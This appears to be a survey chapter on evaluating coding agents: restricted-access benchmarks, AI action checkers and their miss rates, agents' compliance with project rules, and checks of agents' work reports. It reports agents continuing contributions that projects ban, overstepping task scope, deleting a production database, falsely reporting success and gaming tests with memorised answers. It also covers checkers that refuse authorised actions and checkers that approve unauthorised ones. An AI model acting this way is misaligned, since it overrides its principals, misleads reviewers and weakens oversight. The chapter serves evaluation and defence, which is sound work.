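Boundary-Bench (August 2026), the source of the earlier comparison between Codex and Grok Build, repeats the same tasks under increasingly strict limits. Davidovich and colleagues ran 12 bundles on 89 Terminal-Bench tasks, three times at each of three levels. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI ran in their vendors' harnesses, and four others ran in a harness called Terminus-2. Each level keeps the limits of the one before and adds more:

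- **Unrestricted.** The agent is an administrator, with an open network and write access everywhere.
- **No administrator rights.** The agent works as an ordinary user. The network stays open.
- **Strictest.** The agent can reach only 205 approved internet domains and can write only to a small workspace and a few temporary folders. The system also removes the remaining routes to administrator rights.

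The paper calls the strictest level "NIST-derived high" because its restrictions follow a catalogue of security controls from NIST, the US standards agency. The domains come from Anthropic's default list for Claude Code on the web, and the team added none to suit the tasks.

The operating system imposes all of these limits, and every program the agent starts inherits them. Nobody tells the agent about the limits, so it learns of them only through ordinary error messages. Before each run, a script attempted the forbidden operations and confirmed that permitted ones still worked, much as Jarmak recommends. If any check failed, the team discarded the attempt instead of counting it as a failure by the agent.

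Boundary-Bench has two measures:

change in success = restricted success rate − unrestricted success rate

change in cost = 100 × (restricted cost − unrestricted cost) / unrestricted cost

The table shows changes in success and cost at the strictest level for six of the 12 bundles. The change in success is in percentage points and the change in cost is a percentage. For GPT-5.6 Luna under Codex, success fell 18.0 points, from 71.9% to 53.9%, and the cost of one pass through the 89 tasks rose 16%, from $13.28 to $15.41.

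| Model and harness | Unrestricted | No administrator rights | Strictest | Change in success | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5, Grok Build | 82.0% | 73.0% | 74.9% | −7.1 | +167% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 83.9% | 72.3% | 74.2% | −9.7 | +29% |
| Claude Fable 5, Claude Code | 79.0% | 65.9% | 67.8% | −11.2 | +19% |
| Kimi K3, Terminus-2 | 72.3% | 60.3% | 54.7% | −17.6 | +47% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, Codex | 71.9% | 56.6% | 53.9% | −18.0 | +16% |
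| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Code | 73.4% | 60.3% | 55.1% | −18.3 | +21% |

All 12 bundles solved fewer tasks and cost more. The losses ranged from 7.1 to 18.3 points and the cost increases from 16% to 167%. Grok 4.5 had both the smallest loss and the largest cost increase, so a buyer who looked at only one measure would misjudge it. Luna's cost rose by 16% per attempted task but by about 55% per solved task, because it solved fewer tasks.

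The paper gives no confidence intervals for these changes. Success rates typically varied by about 2 points between the three repeats, so the gap between Grok's loss and Sol's could easily be noise, but the gap between Grok's and Sonnet's is too large to be. All the authors work for Accomplish AI, the company that paid for the runs, but they have released the code so that others can repeat them. The Fable row also includes a second model, because Anthropic's safety system passes flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8, which answered 30% of this bundle's requests.

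Removing administrator rights lowered Luna's score by 15.3 points, and all the other restrictions together lowered it by only 2.7 more. Removing administrator rights also caused most of the average loss across the 12 bundles. These results may understate the effect of network limits, because a task that needs both administrator rights and an unapproved site already fails at the middle level, before the network closes. Measuring that effect would require a run with only the network limit.

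The harness also affects how much a model's score drops under access limits. At the strictest level, Grok 4.5 lost 13.9 points in Codex, about twice its loss in Grok Build. Its cost roughly doubled in both harnesses, so the increase seems to come at least partly from the model.

### Tasks that the limits make impossible

Strict limits can make a task impossible. To find such tasks, Davidovich's team replayed each task's reference solution at the strictest level. The solution still worked for 50 tasks. It failed for another 32, but the team could write a new solution that complied with the limits. The remaining seven tasks are impossible as written. Six require the agent to put files in protected system folders, and one requires a file from a site not on the list.

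The seven unsolvable tasks make up 7.9% of the benchmark, so a bundle that normally passes them all could lose 7.9 points however well it adapts. The next table therefore shows the changes on all 89 tasks and on the 82 solvable ones.

| Model | Success, 89 tasks | Success, 82 tasks | Cost, 89 tasks | Cost, 82 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | −7.1 | −2.4 | +167% | +68% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −9.7 | −3.2 | +29% | +24% |
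| Claude Fable 5 | −11.2 | −4.0 | +19% | +11% |
| Kimi K3 | −17.6 | −12.2 | +47% | +20% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −18.0 | −12.2 | +16% | +9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −18.3 | −13.5 | +21% | +20% |

Grok's cost rises the most. By the published totals, one pass through the seven impossible tasks cost about $1.30 without restrictions and $48 at the strictest level, and this difference makes up about 60% of Grok's total cost increase. An agent that recognised and reported early that it couldn't do the tasks would have saved most of that money.

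The 82 tasks are the fairer set for comparing how well agents adapt. A company whose work includes steps its policy forbids should also look at the full set, because its agents will run into the same conflict.

Thirteen runs passed one of the seven impossible tasks, which is to report the number of tokens in a dataset that the agent cannot download. They submitted exactly the expected number, which is all the test checks. The models may have memorised it in training, but the trajectories can't show where it came from.

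The team also found five tests that were stricter than their tasks. In one task, the agent has to build the database program SQLite and make it available to run. Without administrator rights, agents built it in their workspace, but the test checked only the places where an administrator would install it, so every run at the strictest level failed. After the team changed the test to also accept the workspace, 80.6% of those runs passed, compared with 97.2% without restrictions. The pass rate on a second repaired task rose from 0% to 19.4%.

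The other three repairs changed nothing. On one of those tasks, every bundle had failed even without restrictions. On another, the agents had calculated the right statistical results but installed the software in a way that left other sessions unable to find it. The requested installation was still missing, so these failures were fair.

The impossible tasks and faulty tests explain about half of the apparent drop in success. On average, success fell by about 14 points on all 89 tasks and by 8.6 points on the 82 solvable ones. With the repaired tests, it fell by 7.4 points.

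### How restricted runs fail

Davidovich and colleagues sorted the failed runs on the 82 solvable tasks by how long each run lasted. They called a run a timeout if it used at least 95% of its time limit, and an early stop if it was among the shortest tenth of runs on its task. They counted the other failures as wrong solutions, apart from a few service errors.

| Outcome | Unrestricted | No administrator rights | Strictest | Change in points, unrestricted to strictest |
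|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5% | 66.9% | 65.1% | −7.4 |
| Timeout | 12.0% | 14.5% | 16.4% | +4.4 |
| Wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% | 15.5% | +2.7 |
| Early stop | 2.4% | 2.6% | 2.7% | +0.3 |

Timeouts account for 59% of the additional failures and wrong solutions for 37%. The Terminus-2 bundles produced most of the extra timeouts, and some of those runs might succeed with a longer time limit. In the additional Codex failures, the agent almost always finished in time but with a wrong solution, which a reviewer would have to catch.

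The paper concludes that restricted agents don't give up more often, but its categories can't establish that because they depend on when a run ended, not on what the agent wrote at the end. If an agent works for half the available time and then honestly reports that it can't finish, the run counts as a wrong solution, just like a run that produces a broken program with a confident description. A reviewer would much prefer the honest report. Reading the final messages would distinguish the two.

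About a third of the runs with complete records at the strictest level hit at least one block. Most blocked actions were network requests, and many were repeated attempts to reach the same site. Installation programs often retry failed downloads automatically, so these repeats don't show that an agent was trying to defeat the policy. Runs with a block passed less often, but that may be because harder tasks involve more forbidden steps.

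Agents often looked for another way to finish after a block. In a closer study, Luna attempted each of two tasks 100 times with no restrictions and 100 times at the strictest level. The typical cost roughly tripled on both tasks. The success rate stayed at about 84% on one task and fell from 90% to 29% on the other. Failed runs cost about as much as successful ones, so a team that moves an agent to a restricted machine needs a larger budget even for runs that fail.

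Agents' success fell much more on tasks whose reference solutions stopped working under the access limits. Average success fell from 73.8% to 71.8% on the 50 tasks where the original solution still worked, and from 70.3% to 54.5% on the 32 that needed a new one. A company could replay known solutions under its own policy before paying for any agent runs, and expect a larger drop in success on the tasks where those solutions fail.

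All these losses are for agents that had to discover the limits by running into them. Many companies would list the limits in the agent's standing instructions, which might prevent some of the wasted effort. Repeating the experiment with such a list would show how much. Boundary-Bench measures only the losses that the restrictions cause and doesn't test whether the restrictions improve security.

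### Systems that approve or block single actions

A fixed limit blocks a download from an unapproved site whatever the reason for it. Some harnesses also use a second model as a checker, which approves or blocks actions that would normally need the user's approval. Anthropic calls its version auto mode, and OpenAI calls its Auto-review. One reason to use a checker is that users who are asked about every action soon approve nearly all of them. As with any enforced limit, a blocked action fails, but the decision depends on the model's interpretation of what the user allowed.

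A checker can therefore make two kinds of mistake, each with its own rate:

miss rate = dangerous actions approved / all dangerous actions

needless-block rate = harmless actions blocked / all harmless actions

Some evaluators count any action beyond what the user authorised as dangerous. It is easy to let no dangerous actions through by blocking everything, or to block no safe actions by approving everything.

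Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* shows the trade-off between needless blocks and missed dangerous actions. The checker's first stage is a fast filter that leans towards blocking. On its own, it needlessly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents and missed 6.6% of a set of dangerous ones. A second stage rechecks whatever the filter flags. With both stages, needless blocks fell to 0.4%, but misses rose to 17%.

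The dangerous set contained only 52 actions, collected from real sessions in which an agent had overstepped while trying to help. The 17% miss rate therefore amounts to about nine misses, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker recognised the danger but treated something the user had said as consent.

Even if the checker blocks only 0.4% of harmless actions, its false alarms can outnumber its real catches. Suppose, for illustration, that one action in a thousand is dangerous. Out of 100,000 actions, the checker would stop 83 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 400 harmless ones, so roughly five blocks in six would be needless. A needless block usually does little harm, because the agent is given the reason and tries something else. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode hands the decision to the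 user, or ends the run if nobody is there.

Sometimes a needless block leaves no way to proceed. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026), a study of public incidents, describes a Codex user who had authorised the deletion of specific cache folders. The system blocked the deletion with the message "blocked by policy", but did not identify the policy or provide a way to approve the action.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a more recent miss rate for auto mode. The checker blocked 937 of 1,053 planted dangerous commands (89%) and missed 11%, while human testers stopped 13.6%. But these commands were clearly dangerous, unlike many of the earlier 52 actions. The announcement doesn't include new figures on how often the checker blocked commands needlessly, so we can't tell whether it improved or just became stricter.

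OpenAI's *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Auto-review caught 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped. It also approved 99.1% of the real actions submitted to it, judged against users' own approvals. Some of the remaining 0.9% may have deserved a block, since users approve things they shouldn't. Most Codex actions stay inside its restricted environment and never reach Auto-review, so the approval rate over all actions is 99.93%. Comparing that figure with another product's rate per checked action would be badly misleading.

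### When the request leaves the limits unstated

Independent tests on harder cases gave much worse results. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, wrote 128 requests for routine maintenance, such as "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812". In each case, the agent was allowed to touch some jobs or files but not similar ones beside them. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the unauthorised actions (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%) and blocked 19.8% of the authorised ones. Ji's team chose requests near the edge of what the user had allowed, so these results don't contradict Anthropic's 17%.

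*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a November 2026 test that sent the same 128 requests to newer versions of three products. Claude Code's checker missed 54% of unauthorised actions and blocked 37% of authorised ones. The rates were 93% and 10% for Codex, and 80% and 31% for Qwen Code. These figures can't be used to rank the products, because each checker judged its own agent's actions, and the number of unauthorised actions ranged from 24 to 84.

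Adding a checker's miss rate to its rate of needless blocks gives a quick test of whether it can tell unauthorised actions from the rest. A checker that blocked 30% of all actions at random would miss 70% of the unauthorised ones and needlessly block 30% of the others, for a total of 100%. The totals here are 91%, 103% and 111%, and the result from Ji's team comes to 101%, so the checkers did little or no better than chance on these requests. Codex's 10% rate of needless blocks would look respectable if its miss rate were left out.

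Using a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, as the checker reduced Claude Code's misses from 10 of 24 to one but did not solve the problem. Opus had refused to answer every request that reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, needless blocks rose from 23 to 134, so an evaluator who looked only at misses would have wrongly recorded a large improvement.

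A simpler explanation for many of the misses is that the checker had no access to the rule being broken. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The answer key allows the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the request doesn't mention this limit, and the checker approved the deletion of someone else's. A cautious checker might still have blocked that deletion because nobody had clearly authorised it. Of the 143 unauthorised actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read.

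Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating whose files or jobs the agent could change, and in which part of the system. The checkers judged the same recorded actions again.

| Checker | Misses, original request | Misses, scope stated | Needless blocks, original request | Needless blocks, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
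| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell for all three products, although the drop in Codex's needless blocks could be due to chance. Making a checker stricter or more lenient usually reduces one kind of error and increases the other, whereas giving it better information reduced both. The columns for the original request differ slightly from the earlier rates because the checkers are inconsistent. Claude Code's checker, tested three times on the same 24 actions, missed 13, 10 and 16 of them.

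Beno (2026) found a similar effect in a larger study, *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, which tested models that score each action against 23 separate rules. With one-sentence rules, eight leading models wrongly applied a rule 1.2% to 2.7% of the time. Because a single false alarm interrupts the agent, they interrupted 12% to 32% of harmless actions. Adding examples of what each rule does and does not cover cut one model's interruptions of harmless actions from 30.6% to 4.8% and raised the share of rule violations it detected from 89.3% to 98.2%. Beno works for a company that sells such a system, and language models wrote the test cases, so rates in real use may differ.

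Stating the limits clearly helped the agents as well as the checkers. When Yang's team reran all 128 tasks with the scope stated, none of the three agents proposed an unauthorised action in 384 runs. With the original requests, 13 to 54 of the 128 tasks had ended with an unauthorised change, depending on the agent. The added sentences came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct, which a busy developer's instructions often won't be.

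## Checks of an agent's conduct against written project rules

Limits on which files an agent may change cover only part of what a project expects. Most established projects also publish rules for contributors, such as how to write commit messages, when to add tests and whether to disclose AI help. The computing environment enforces few of these rules, so an agent can break one and still pass the hidden tests, as in the invented login case. To measure how often this happens, evaluators have started writing programs that check each run against the written rules.

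### From a sentence to a program

In *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, Truong, Goh and colleagues (2026) built 823 such checkers for a benchmark called SWE-CC. Each checker has a precondition, which finds everything in the run that the rule applies to, and a postcondition, which checks whether the agent followed the rule there.

For example, SymPy limits the first line of a commit message to 71 characters. (A commit is a saved set of changes, and the first line of its message summarizes them.) The precondition collects every commit the agent made, and the postcondition checks that each first line has at most 71 characters. If the agent made no commits, the result is "not applicable", and the agent gets no credit for following the rule.

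A rule's precondition must select every situation in which the agent could follow or break the rule. If a project forbids force-pushing, which overwrites the shared history, the precondition must select every push, because a checker that collected only forced pushes could report violations but not compliance.

To check some rules, evaluators also need the agent's trajectory. If a project requires contributors to run the tests before committing, two agents could submit identical code even though only one ran the tests first.

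Only 294 of the 823 checkers apply their rule exactly. The rest test for a visible sign of what the rule requires. For example, Django requires commit summaries in the past tense, so the checker accepts a summary if its leading verb ends in "-ed" or appears in a list of 118 irregular forms. Its verdicts matched a reader's on 99.6% of 3,661 commits. A checker can also return no verdict when the run doesn't contain enough evidence.

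Claude Opus 5 extracted 1,759 rules from the documentation of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified. The team kept the mandatory rules that concerned the contributor's own actions and that a program could check. Claude then wrote the checkers.

### Rules that most agents never read

Truong and colleagues ran four models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi K2.5) in two harnesses, mini-SWE-agent and OpenHands, on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The agent had to fix the issue, make a commit and write a pull request description. In one condition, the prompt gave the web address of the project's guidelines and told the agent to read them first. In the other, the agent had a local file with all the extracted rules.

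Agents that had to find the rules themselves broke 43.1% of the applicable rules on which a checker reached a verdict, pooled across runs. Truong and colleagues also report that the average run that resolved its task broke 7.7 of 22.6 applicable rules, or 34.1%. This per-run rate is lower because it counts rules without a verdict as if the agent had kept them. By the published counts, only about 18 rules per run received a verdict, and 7.7 out of 18 is about 43%.

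The missing verdicts are concentrated among rules on code quality, where checkers reached a verdict on only 27% of the applicable rules, and rules on tests, where they reached one on 64%. This is because checking many of these rules requires a type checker or a test run in the project's full environment. The study therefore provides the least evidence on these two categories, which probably include some of the rules that matter most to maintainers.

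The 43.1% comes mostly from runs in which agents worked without the rules. Agents were told to read the guidelines but tried to fetch them in only 28.9% of runs, and they retrieved any of the rules in just 12.6%. The harness was partly responsible. GPT-5.6 Luna retrieved rules in 43.2% of its runs under OpenHands but in 13.2% under mini-SWE-agent. Some fetches failed because the harness capped how much output it passed to the model.

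With the rules in a local file, agents followed 65.7% of the applicable rules, up from 56.9%, and their resolve rates changed by no more than two percentage points. Luna's compliance rose the most, by 15.8 points under mini-SWE-agent. Kimi's rose by only 1.0 point there, but it opened the file in just 42.6% of its runs. The file may help more than ordinary documentation would, since it contains the same short statements that Claude used to write the checkers.

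The gains depended on the type of rule. Agents already followed 84% of the programming style rules without the file, probably because the models had learned common conventions in training, and adding the file hardly changed that rate. Compliance rose from about 62% to 89% for rules on commits, but only from about 18% to 29% for rules on AI-assisted contributions.

### What counts as a violation

Only 37 rules cover AI-assisted contributions, but nearly all of them apply in every run, and they have a large effect on the overall result. By the published counts, they account for about 39% of all violations when agents had to find the rules. Without them, agents would have broken about 33% of the applicable rules instead of 43%. Some of these rules require a person to certify that they have read and understood the change, which an agent working alone cannot truthfully do. SWE-CC has 18 checkers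 for rules that address a human in this way and scores them like the others.

This also affects another main result of the study, that 50.3% of the violations in resolved runs appeared only in the trajectory. Only 73 of the 823 rules need a trajectory to check, and the labelling guide counts rules about disclosing how the work was produced among them. Many of these violations are therefore probably missing AI disclosures rather than skipped tests. A reviewer who knew that an agent had written the pull request could notice a missing disclosure without the trajectory.

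SWE-CC also gives every rule the same weight, so a commit message in the wrong tense counts as much as a skipped test run. Breaking a rule can do far more damage than either, as when an agent deleted a production database during a code freeze. A team that uses such checkers should decide which rules would block a merge and report the results for those rules separately.

Two software engineers independently reviewed 150 of the checkers and accepted an estimated 87.2% (95% interval 82.1% to 92.3%), so roughly one checker in eight may be wrong. Most of their disagreements concerned preconditions broader than the rule, which can produce false violations. Imprecise checkers are unlikely to explain the overall result, though, because no compliance rate changed by more than 4.7 points when Truong and colleagues used only the 294 exact checkers.

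A harder problem is that the rules come from documentation published in 2026, while the SWE-bench snapshots are all years older. An agent may have broken a rule that did not exist at the time of the snapshot, or one that refers to files and tools the snapshot lacks. The checkers grade only what the agent wrote or changed, which reduces the problem but can't remove it.

The resolve rates, which reach 94.4% for DeepSeek V4 Flash under OpenHands, may be partly due to agents copying the published fixes. The prompt for mini-SWE-agent told agents that they had outbound network access, and OpenHands gave them a browser, so the fixes were almost certainly reachable. The paper describes no blocked sites and no check for copied fixes. Nobody has shown that the agents copied, but the suspicion is reasonable because DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 20 points higher with open web access in the MemDev-Bench team's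 trial. DeepSeek also had the best compliance rates. If it did copy, some of that compliance may come from the original developers' code, which would already follow the project's style. The team has released the trajectories, so this can be checked.

Studying real projects avoids the mismatch between old code and new rules. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, linked 621 snapshots of instruction files such as AGENTS.md to 6,541 commits that agents had made in 268 repositories. They had a language model write checking scripts, and accepted a script only if it passed enough test cases and a second, independently written script supported it. Agents followed the instructions more often than not, but compliance split sharply between instructions they followed consistently and ones they never followed. A team should therefore measure compliance with each rule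 separately, since an average doesn't show which instructions need rewriting or enforcement. The scripts examined only commits, so they could not check rules about how the agent worked.

### When a project restricts AI contributions

The AI rules that did so badly in SWE-CC have a benchmark of their own, RepoComplianceBench (July 2026). In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) collected 455 rules from 102 open-source communities and selected 106 issues from 49 repositories. Each issue tests one of four kinds of rule:

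- **Refuse:** the project accepts no AI-generated contributions.
- **Disclose:** the contributor must say that an AI helped.
- **Verify:** the contributor must run certain checks before submitting.
- **Hand off:** a person must do a particular step, such as opening the pull request.

The design avoids two of SWE-CC's problems. Each rule had to exist in the repository at the time of the snapshot, and the researchers discarded any run that retrieved the published fix.

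The study tested four bundles of model and harness: DeepSeek-V4-Pro in OpenCode, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.5 in Codex, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code. In the first condition, the agents had only the repository. In the second, the harness also automatically loaded an instruction file with a general reminder to follow the project's AI policy. In the third, the file quoted the rule. Agents that had broken a rule in the first condition then received a message naming it and had one chance to correct their work. The table gives the lowest and highest compliance among the four bundles. The last column also counts runs that complied from the start.

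| Rule | No reminder | General reminder | Rule quoted | After feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0% | 0–3% | 0–10% | 0–23% |
| Disclose | 17–40% | 14–60% | 20–77% | 55–97% |
| Verify | 4–92% | 8–84% | 8–92% | 90–100% |
| Hand off | 0% | – | – | 0–33% |

Without a reminder, agents opened the file containing the relevant rule in 12 of 347 runs. GPT-5.5's high verification rate was therefore mostly due to its tendency to run checks anyway, rather than to following the project's rules.

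The results show improved verification only from feedback, although according to the paper's summary, reminders, quoted rules and feedback all improved both disclosure and verification. GPT-5.3-Codex ran a required check in 4% of runs without a reminder, 8% with either form of reminder and 100% after feedback. Quoting the rule did increase disclosure for three of the four bundles. GPT-5.3-Codex reached only 55% disclosure even after feedback because it often named the wrong company as the maker of the AI. The feedback always named the rule the agent had broken, so a project would need a reliable checker to reproduce these gains.

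Bans had almost no effect. GPT-5.5 kept its contribution in all 30 runs, even after a message quoted the ban and asked it to withdraw the work. With about 30 runs per bundle, a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to 12%, and each hand-off result comes from only nine or ten runs.

The meaning of these failures is open to some dispute. Nothing left the test environment, so the benchmark treats a commit and a pull request description as a submission. An agent complies only if it declines and gives the project's policy as its reason. One that wrote the fix but warned the user not to submit it would presumably fail, although the user could still respect the ban. But most of the agents read the ban and carried on anyway. Yang, He and Zhou recommend enforcing bans outside the agent, for example with an automated check that blocks the merge.

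### Doing more than the task required

Even without any project rules, a request implies limits. A developer who asks an agent to run a function doesn't expect it to edit other files or install new packages. SWE-Misbehavior, a benchmark that Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) present in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, uses small tasks from 115 repositories, such as writing one function, moving or deleting a file, or running a function. It records 11 kinds of misbehaviour:

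- **Code:** invalid syntax, changes to surrounding code, changes to the function's signature (its name and inputs), and changes to code or comments that should have stayed the same.
- **Files:** unrequested creation, unrequested updates, unrequested deletion, and reading too few or too many files.
- **System:** needless changes to the computing environment, and excessive use of resources.
- **Task:** failure to do what the user requested.

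Programs detect seven of these by comparing the project before and after the run, and a language model judges the other four from the log. The table shows the average rate across all 11 measures.

| Harness and model | Writing functions | Managing files | Running or testing code |
|---|---|---|---|
| smolagents, GPT-5 | 8.5% | 11.9% | 10.6% |
| smolagents, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.9% | 16.9% | 14.5% |
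| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 10.0% | 11.9% | 14.6% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.1% | 16.4% | 25.1% |
| Agno, GPT-5 | 19.4% | 18.8% | 18.1% |
| Agno, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.3% | 15.3% | 19.1% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.8% | 8.5% | 19.0% |

These averages combine invalid code, task failure and overstepping, so they are a poor guide to whether an agent stays within its task. In the last column, Claude Code and Agno with GPT-5 have similar scores, but Agno failed 98% of the tasks and Claude Code failed 0.5%. Claude Code's score is high mainly because it left an unrequested file behind in 79% of runs and read the wrong set of files in 73.5%.

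Individual measures are more informative. When Gemini 2.5 Flash ran or tested code, it needlessly changed the environment in 53% of runs under OpenHands, 11% under smolagents and 5% under Agno. Since the model was the same, the harness must have contributed to the difference. Do and colleagues also found that OpenHands kept write access to files during tasks that only required reading.

With Gemini 2.5 Flash, adding written permission rules to the prompt barely changed the average rate of misbehaviour, which went from 12.8% to 13.0% under smolagents and from 18.2% to 17.0% under OpenHands. Adding five specialised tools, such as one that can edit only a single function, lowered the rates to 10.5% and 15.8%. The rates were lowest when a second model chose the rules and tools for each task. They fell to 6.1% under smolagents and 12.3% under OpenHands, which are 52% and 32% below the original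 rates.

Only part of the 52% is a reduction in overstepping. More than 40% of it came from the measure of whether the agent read the right files, and one of the new tools lists the files a given file depends on. Needless changes to the environment rose slightly under smolagents, from 6.5% to 7.4%. The team designed the tools around the failures in this benchmark, so the gain may be smaller on other work. The tools also don't enforce limits, because an OpenHands agent can still use the ordinary file editor or the shell.

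### Requirements from past code reviews

Many of a project's requirements appear only in maintainers' review comments on earlier changes, not in any guideline. Two benchmarks collect requirements from these comments but check compliance differently.

*SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has a test for each requirement. In one task, code that saves a table of data should raise an error if it encounters an unsupported data type. The first test checks that the error occurs. The reviewer also requires the error message to name the type, and a second test checks for that name. The team adapted requirements like this one to 303 repair tasks in 75 Python repositories.

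Four models using mini-SWE-agent produced 644 patches that passed the first kind of test. Of these, 221 (34%) failed the second, even though the agent had received the requirement in writing. The team kept a task only if a natural fix could work and still break the requirement, so the 34% is not an estimate of how often ordinary patches would fail review.

Stating the requirement to GPT-5.5 raised the share of its working patches that met the requirement from 54.6% to 70.5%, and it produced almost as many working patches as before. GPT-5.4-mini also met the requirement more often, but the share of tasks it fixed at all fell from 71.6% to 61.7%. Each model attempted each task only once per condition, so the exact sizes of these changes are uncertain. An agent that isn't given the requirement may fail only because it could not guess what the reviewer wanted, as with the hidden names in benchmark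 tests.

Other review comments concern design choices that are hard to test. SWE-Shield, the benchmark in *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), links 1,787 of them to 495 issues. In one Django issue, a query returned duplicate results. Developers had merged a simple fix years earlier but withdrawn it because it didn't work properly with one type of database. An agent using Gemini 3 Pro chose the same fix, and it passed every benchmark test.

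Three language models vote on whether each patch satisfies a requirement, violates it or falls outside it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 in SWE-agent, the best combination by this measure, satisfied every applicable requirement on 50.2% of issues and violated at least one on 37.2%, while no requirement applied on the rest. Passing the tests was almost no indication of whether a patch met these requirements. When the agent received the requirements and revised its patch, its violation rate fell only to 30.8%.

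The judges agreed with human experts on 80.8% of a sample. The reported kappa of 0.79 looks too high for that level of agreement. With three possible verdicts, and judges and experts using them in similar proportions, the two would agree by chance at least a third of the time, which limits kappa to about 0.71. The judges are still useful for comparing agents, but their errors could account for a difference of a few points.

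### Matching the check to the rule

| Type of check | Rules it suits | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that inspects the run | Rules that leave a clear sign in files, commits or commands | Commit summary of at most 71 characters | The sign may not match what the rule means |
| Test of the finished code | Rules about how the code behaves | An error message names the unsupported type | Each task needs its own test |
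| Language-model judge | Rules that depend on reasons or context | The agent declined because of a ban | The judge can be wrong or inconsistent |

Programs are the best choice for rules they can check. SWE-CC's checkers take about a fifth of a second per run and always return the same verdict for the same record. But SWE-CC had to leave out rules without a stated standard, and He et al. dropped review comments too vague to test.

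Language models can judge compliance with some of those rules, but their verdicts need to be checked against human judgments for each kind of question. In SWE-Misbehavior, the main judge agreed with human annotators 96.5% of the time on whether the agent had read the right files, but only 72% of the time on whether it had done the task. For some judges and measures, kappa was close to zero or negative despite high agreement, largely because one verdict was much more common than the other. RepoComplianceBench limits the judge's discretion by asking fixed questions and requiring evidence from the trajectory for every answer. It counts uncertain answers as violations, which could overstate how often agents break the rules.

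None of these methods can establish how much compliance a project should expect. Yu and colleagues found that even some project-approved patches by human developers did not fully meet the design requirements. Truong and colleagues report no compliance rate for human contributors. Running SWE-CC's checkers on the original developers' commits would provide that rate for the rules that need no trajectory, provided that the evaluator used the rules in force when the commits were made.

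## Checks of agents' reports against the record of their work

An evaluator who has the agent's trajectory can check both what the agent did and whether it reported its work accurately. Most benchmarks ignore the report. For example, Cuadron and Gupta run fixed tests on their chains of requests that grade only the code, so a false report does not lower the agent's score.

The agent's report needs its own grade because it can be false even when the code is right, as in the invented login case. An agent that fixes half a bug and says so has failed the task, but its report is accurate and the developer knows what is left to do.

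Jarmak describes an experiment by Park and Choi (2026) in which the system relied on the agent's own report to decide whether to accept each change. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 rounds, although 56% of the measured changes had no effect or made the result worse. The system accepted every change, and its best result declined by 19%.

### One claim at a time

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, check reports claim by claim. They extract each checkable statement about the work, then search the trajectory for evidence about the same object, under the same conditions and in the same version of the code. In one session, an agent pushed a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The health check was real, but it was for the previous version, as the new one had not started.

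A claim is faithful if the evidence supports it, and unfaithful if the evidence contradicts it or the claim goes beyond the evidence. If the records can't settle the matter, the claim stays unresolved. The lack of a test alone does not make a claim unfaithful.

The login report contains three claims. The diff supports "Fixed the empty-password bug" because it adds the missing check. The tool calls contradict "Ran the full test suite" because they show that the agent ran only one test file. "All tests pass" is broader than the evidence, which covers only three tests.

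In a real case from the study, an agent made a sensible-looking change but described its effect falsely. A user had reported errors about missing database tables. The agent added calls to a routine that should have created them, and reported that this "ensures tables exist" before other parts of the program need them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. When challenged, the agent reread the routine and found that it threw away every block of database commands because each block began with a comment.

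The agent had added the calls, so a reviewer who compared the report with the diff would have found them in place. But the report's claim about their effect was false. The user's restart is good evidence against that claim because it tested the code that the report described. If the agent had edited the routine again before the restart, the same errors would have been much weaker evidence against the original claim.

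### What agents misreport

To find out which mistakes are common, Yang and colleagues started with 1,221 passages that *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had labelled as inaccurate self-reporting. They worked with sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection of logs from real use, and kept cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent admitted the problem. This gave 395 claims. They classified 339 but didn't have sufficient records to classify the other 56.

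| Category | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 (69.3%) | "Done", after 225 tests passed but the agent had pushed the work to the wrong repository |
| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | 14 pending to-do items, when the folder held 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | One audio component blamed for silence, although nothing had isolated it as the cause |
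| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | A fix "already on that PR", which had merged over an hour before the fix existed |

A few claims fall into more than one category. In the largest group of overstated successes, with 110 claims, the agent said something was complete when a required part was missing. In another 71, it promised behaviour under a condition that the code did not handle. In 56, including the database case, it treated an intermediate step as proof that the whole thing worked.

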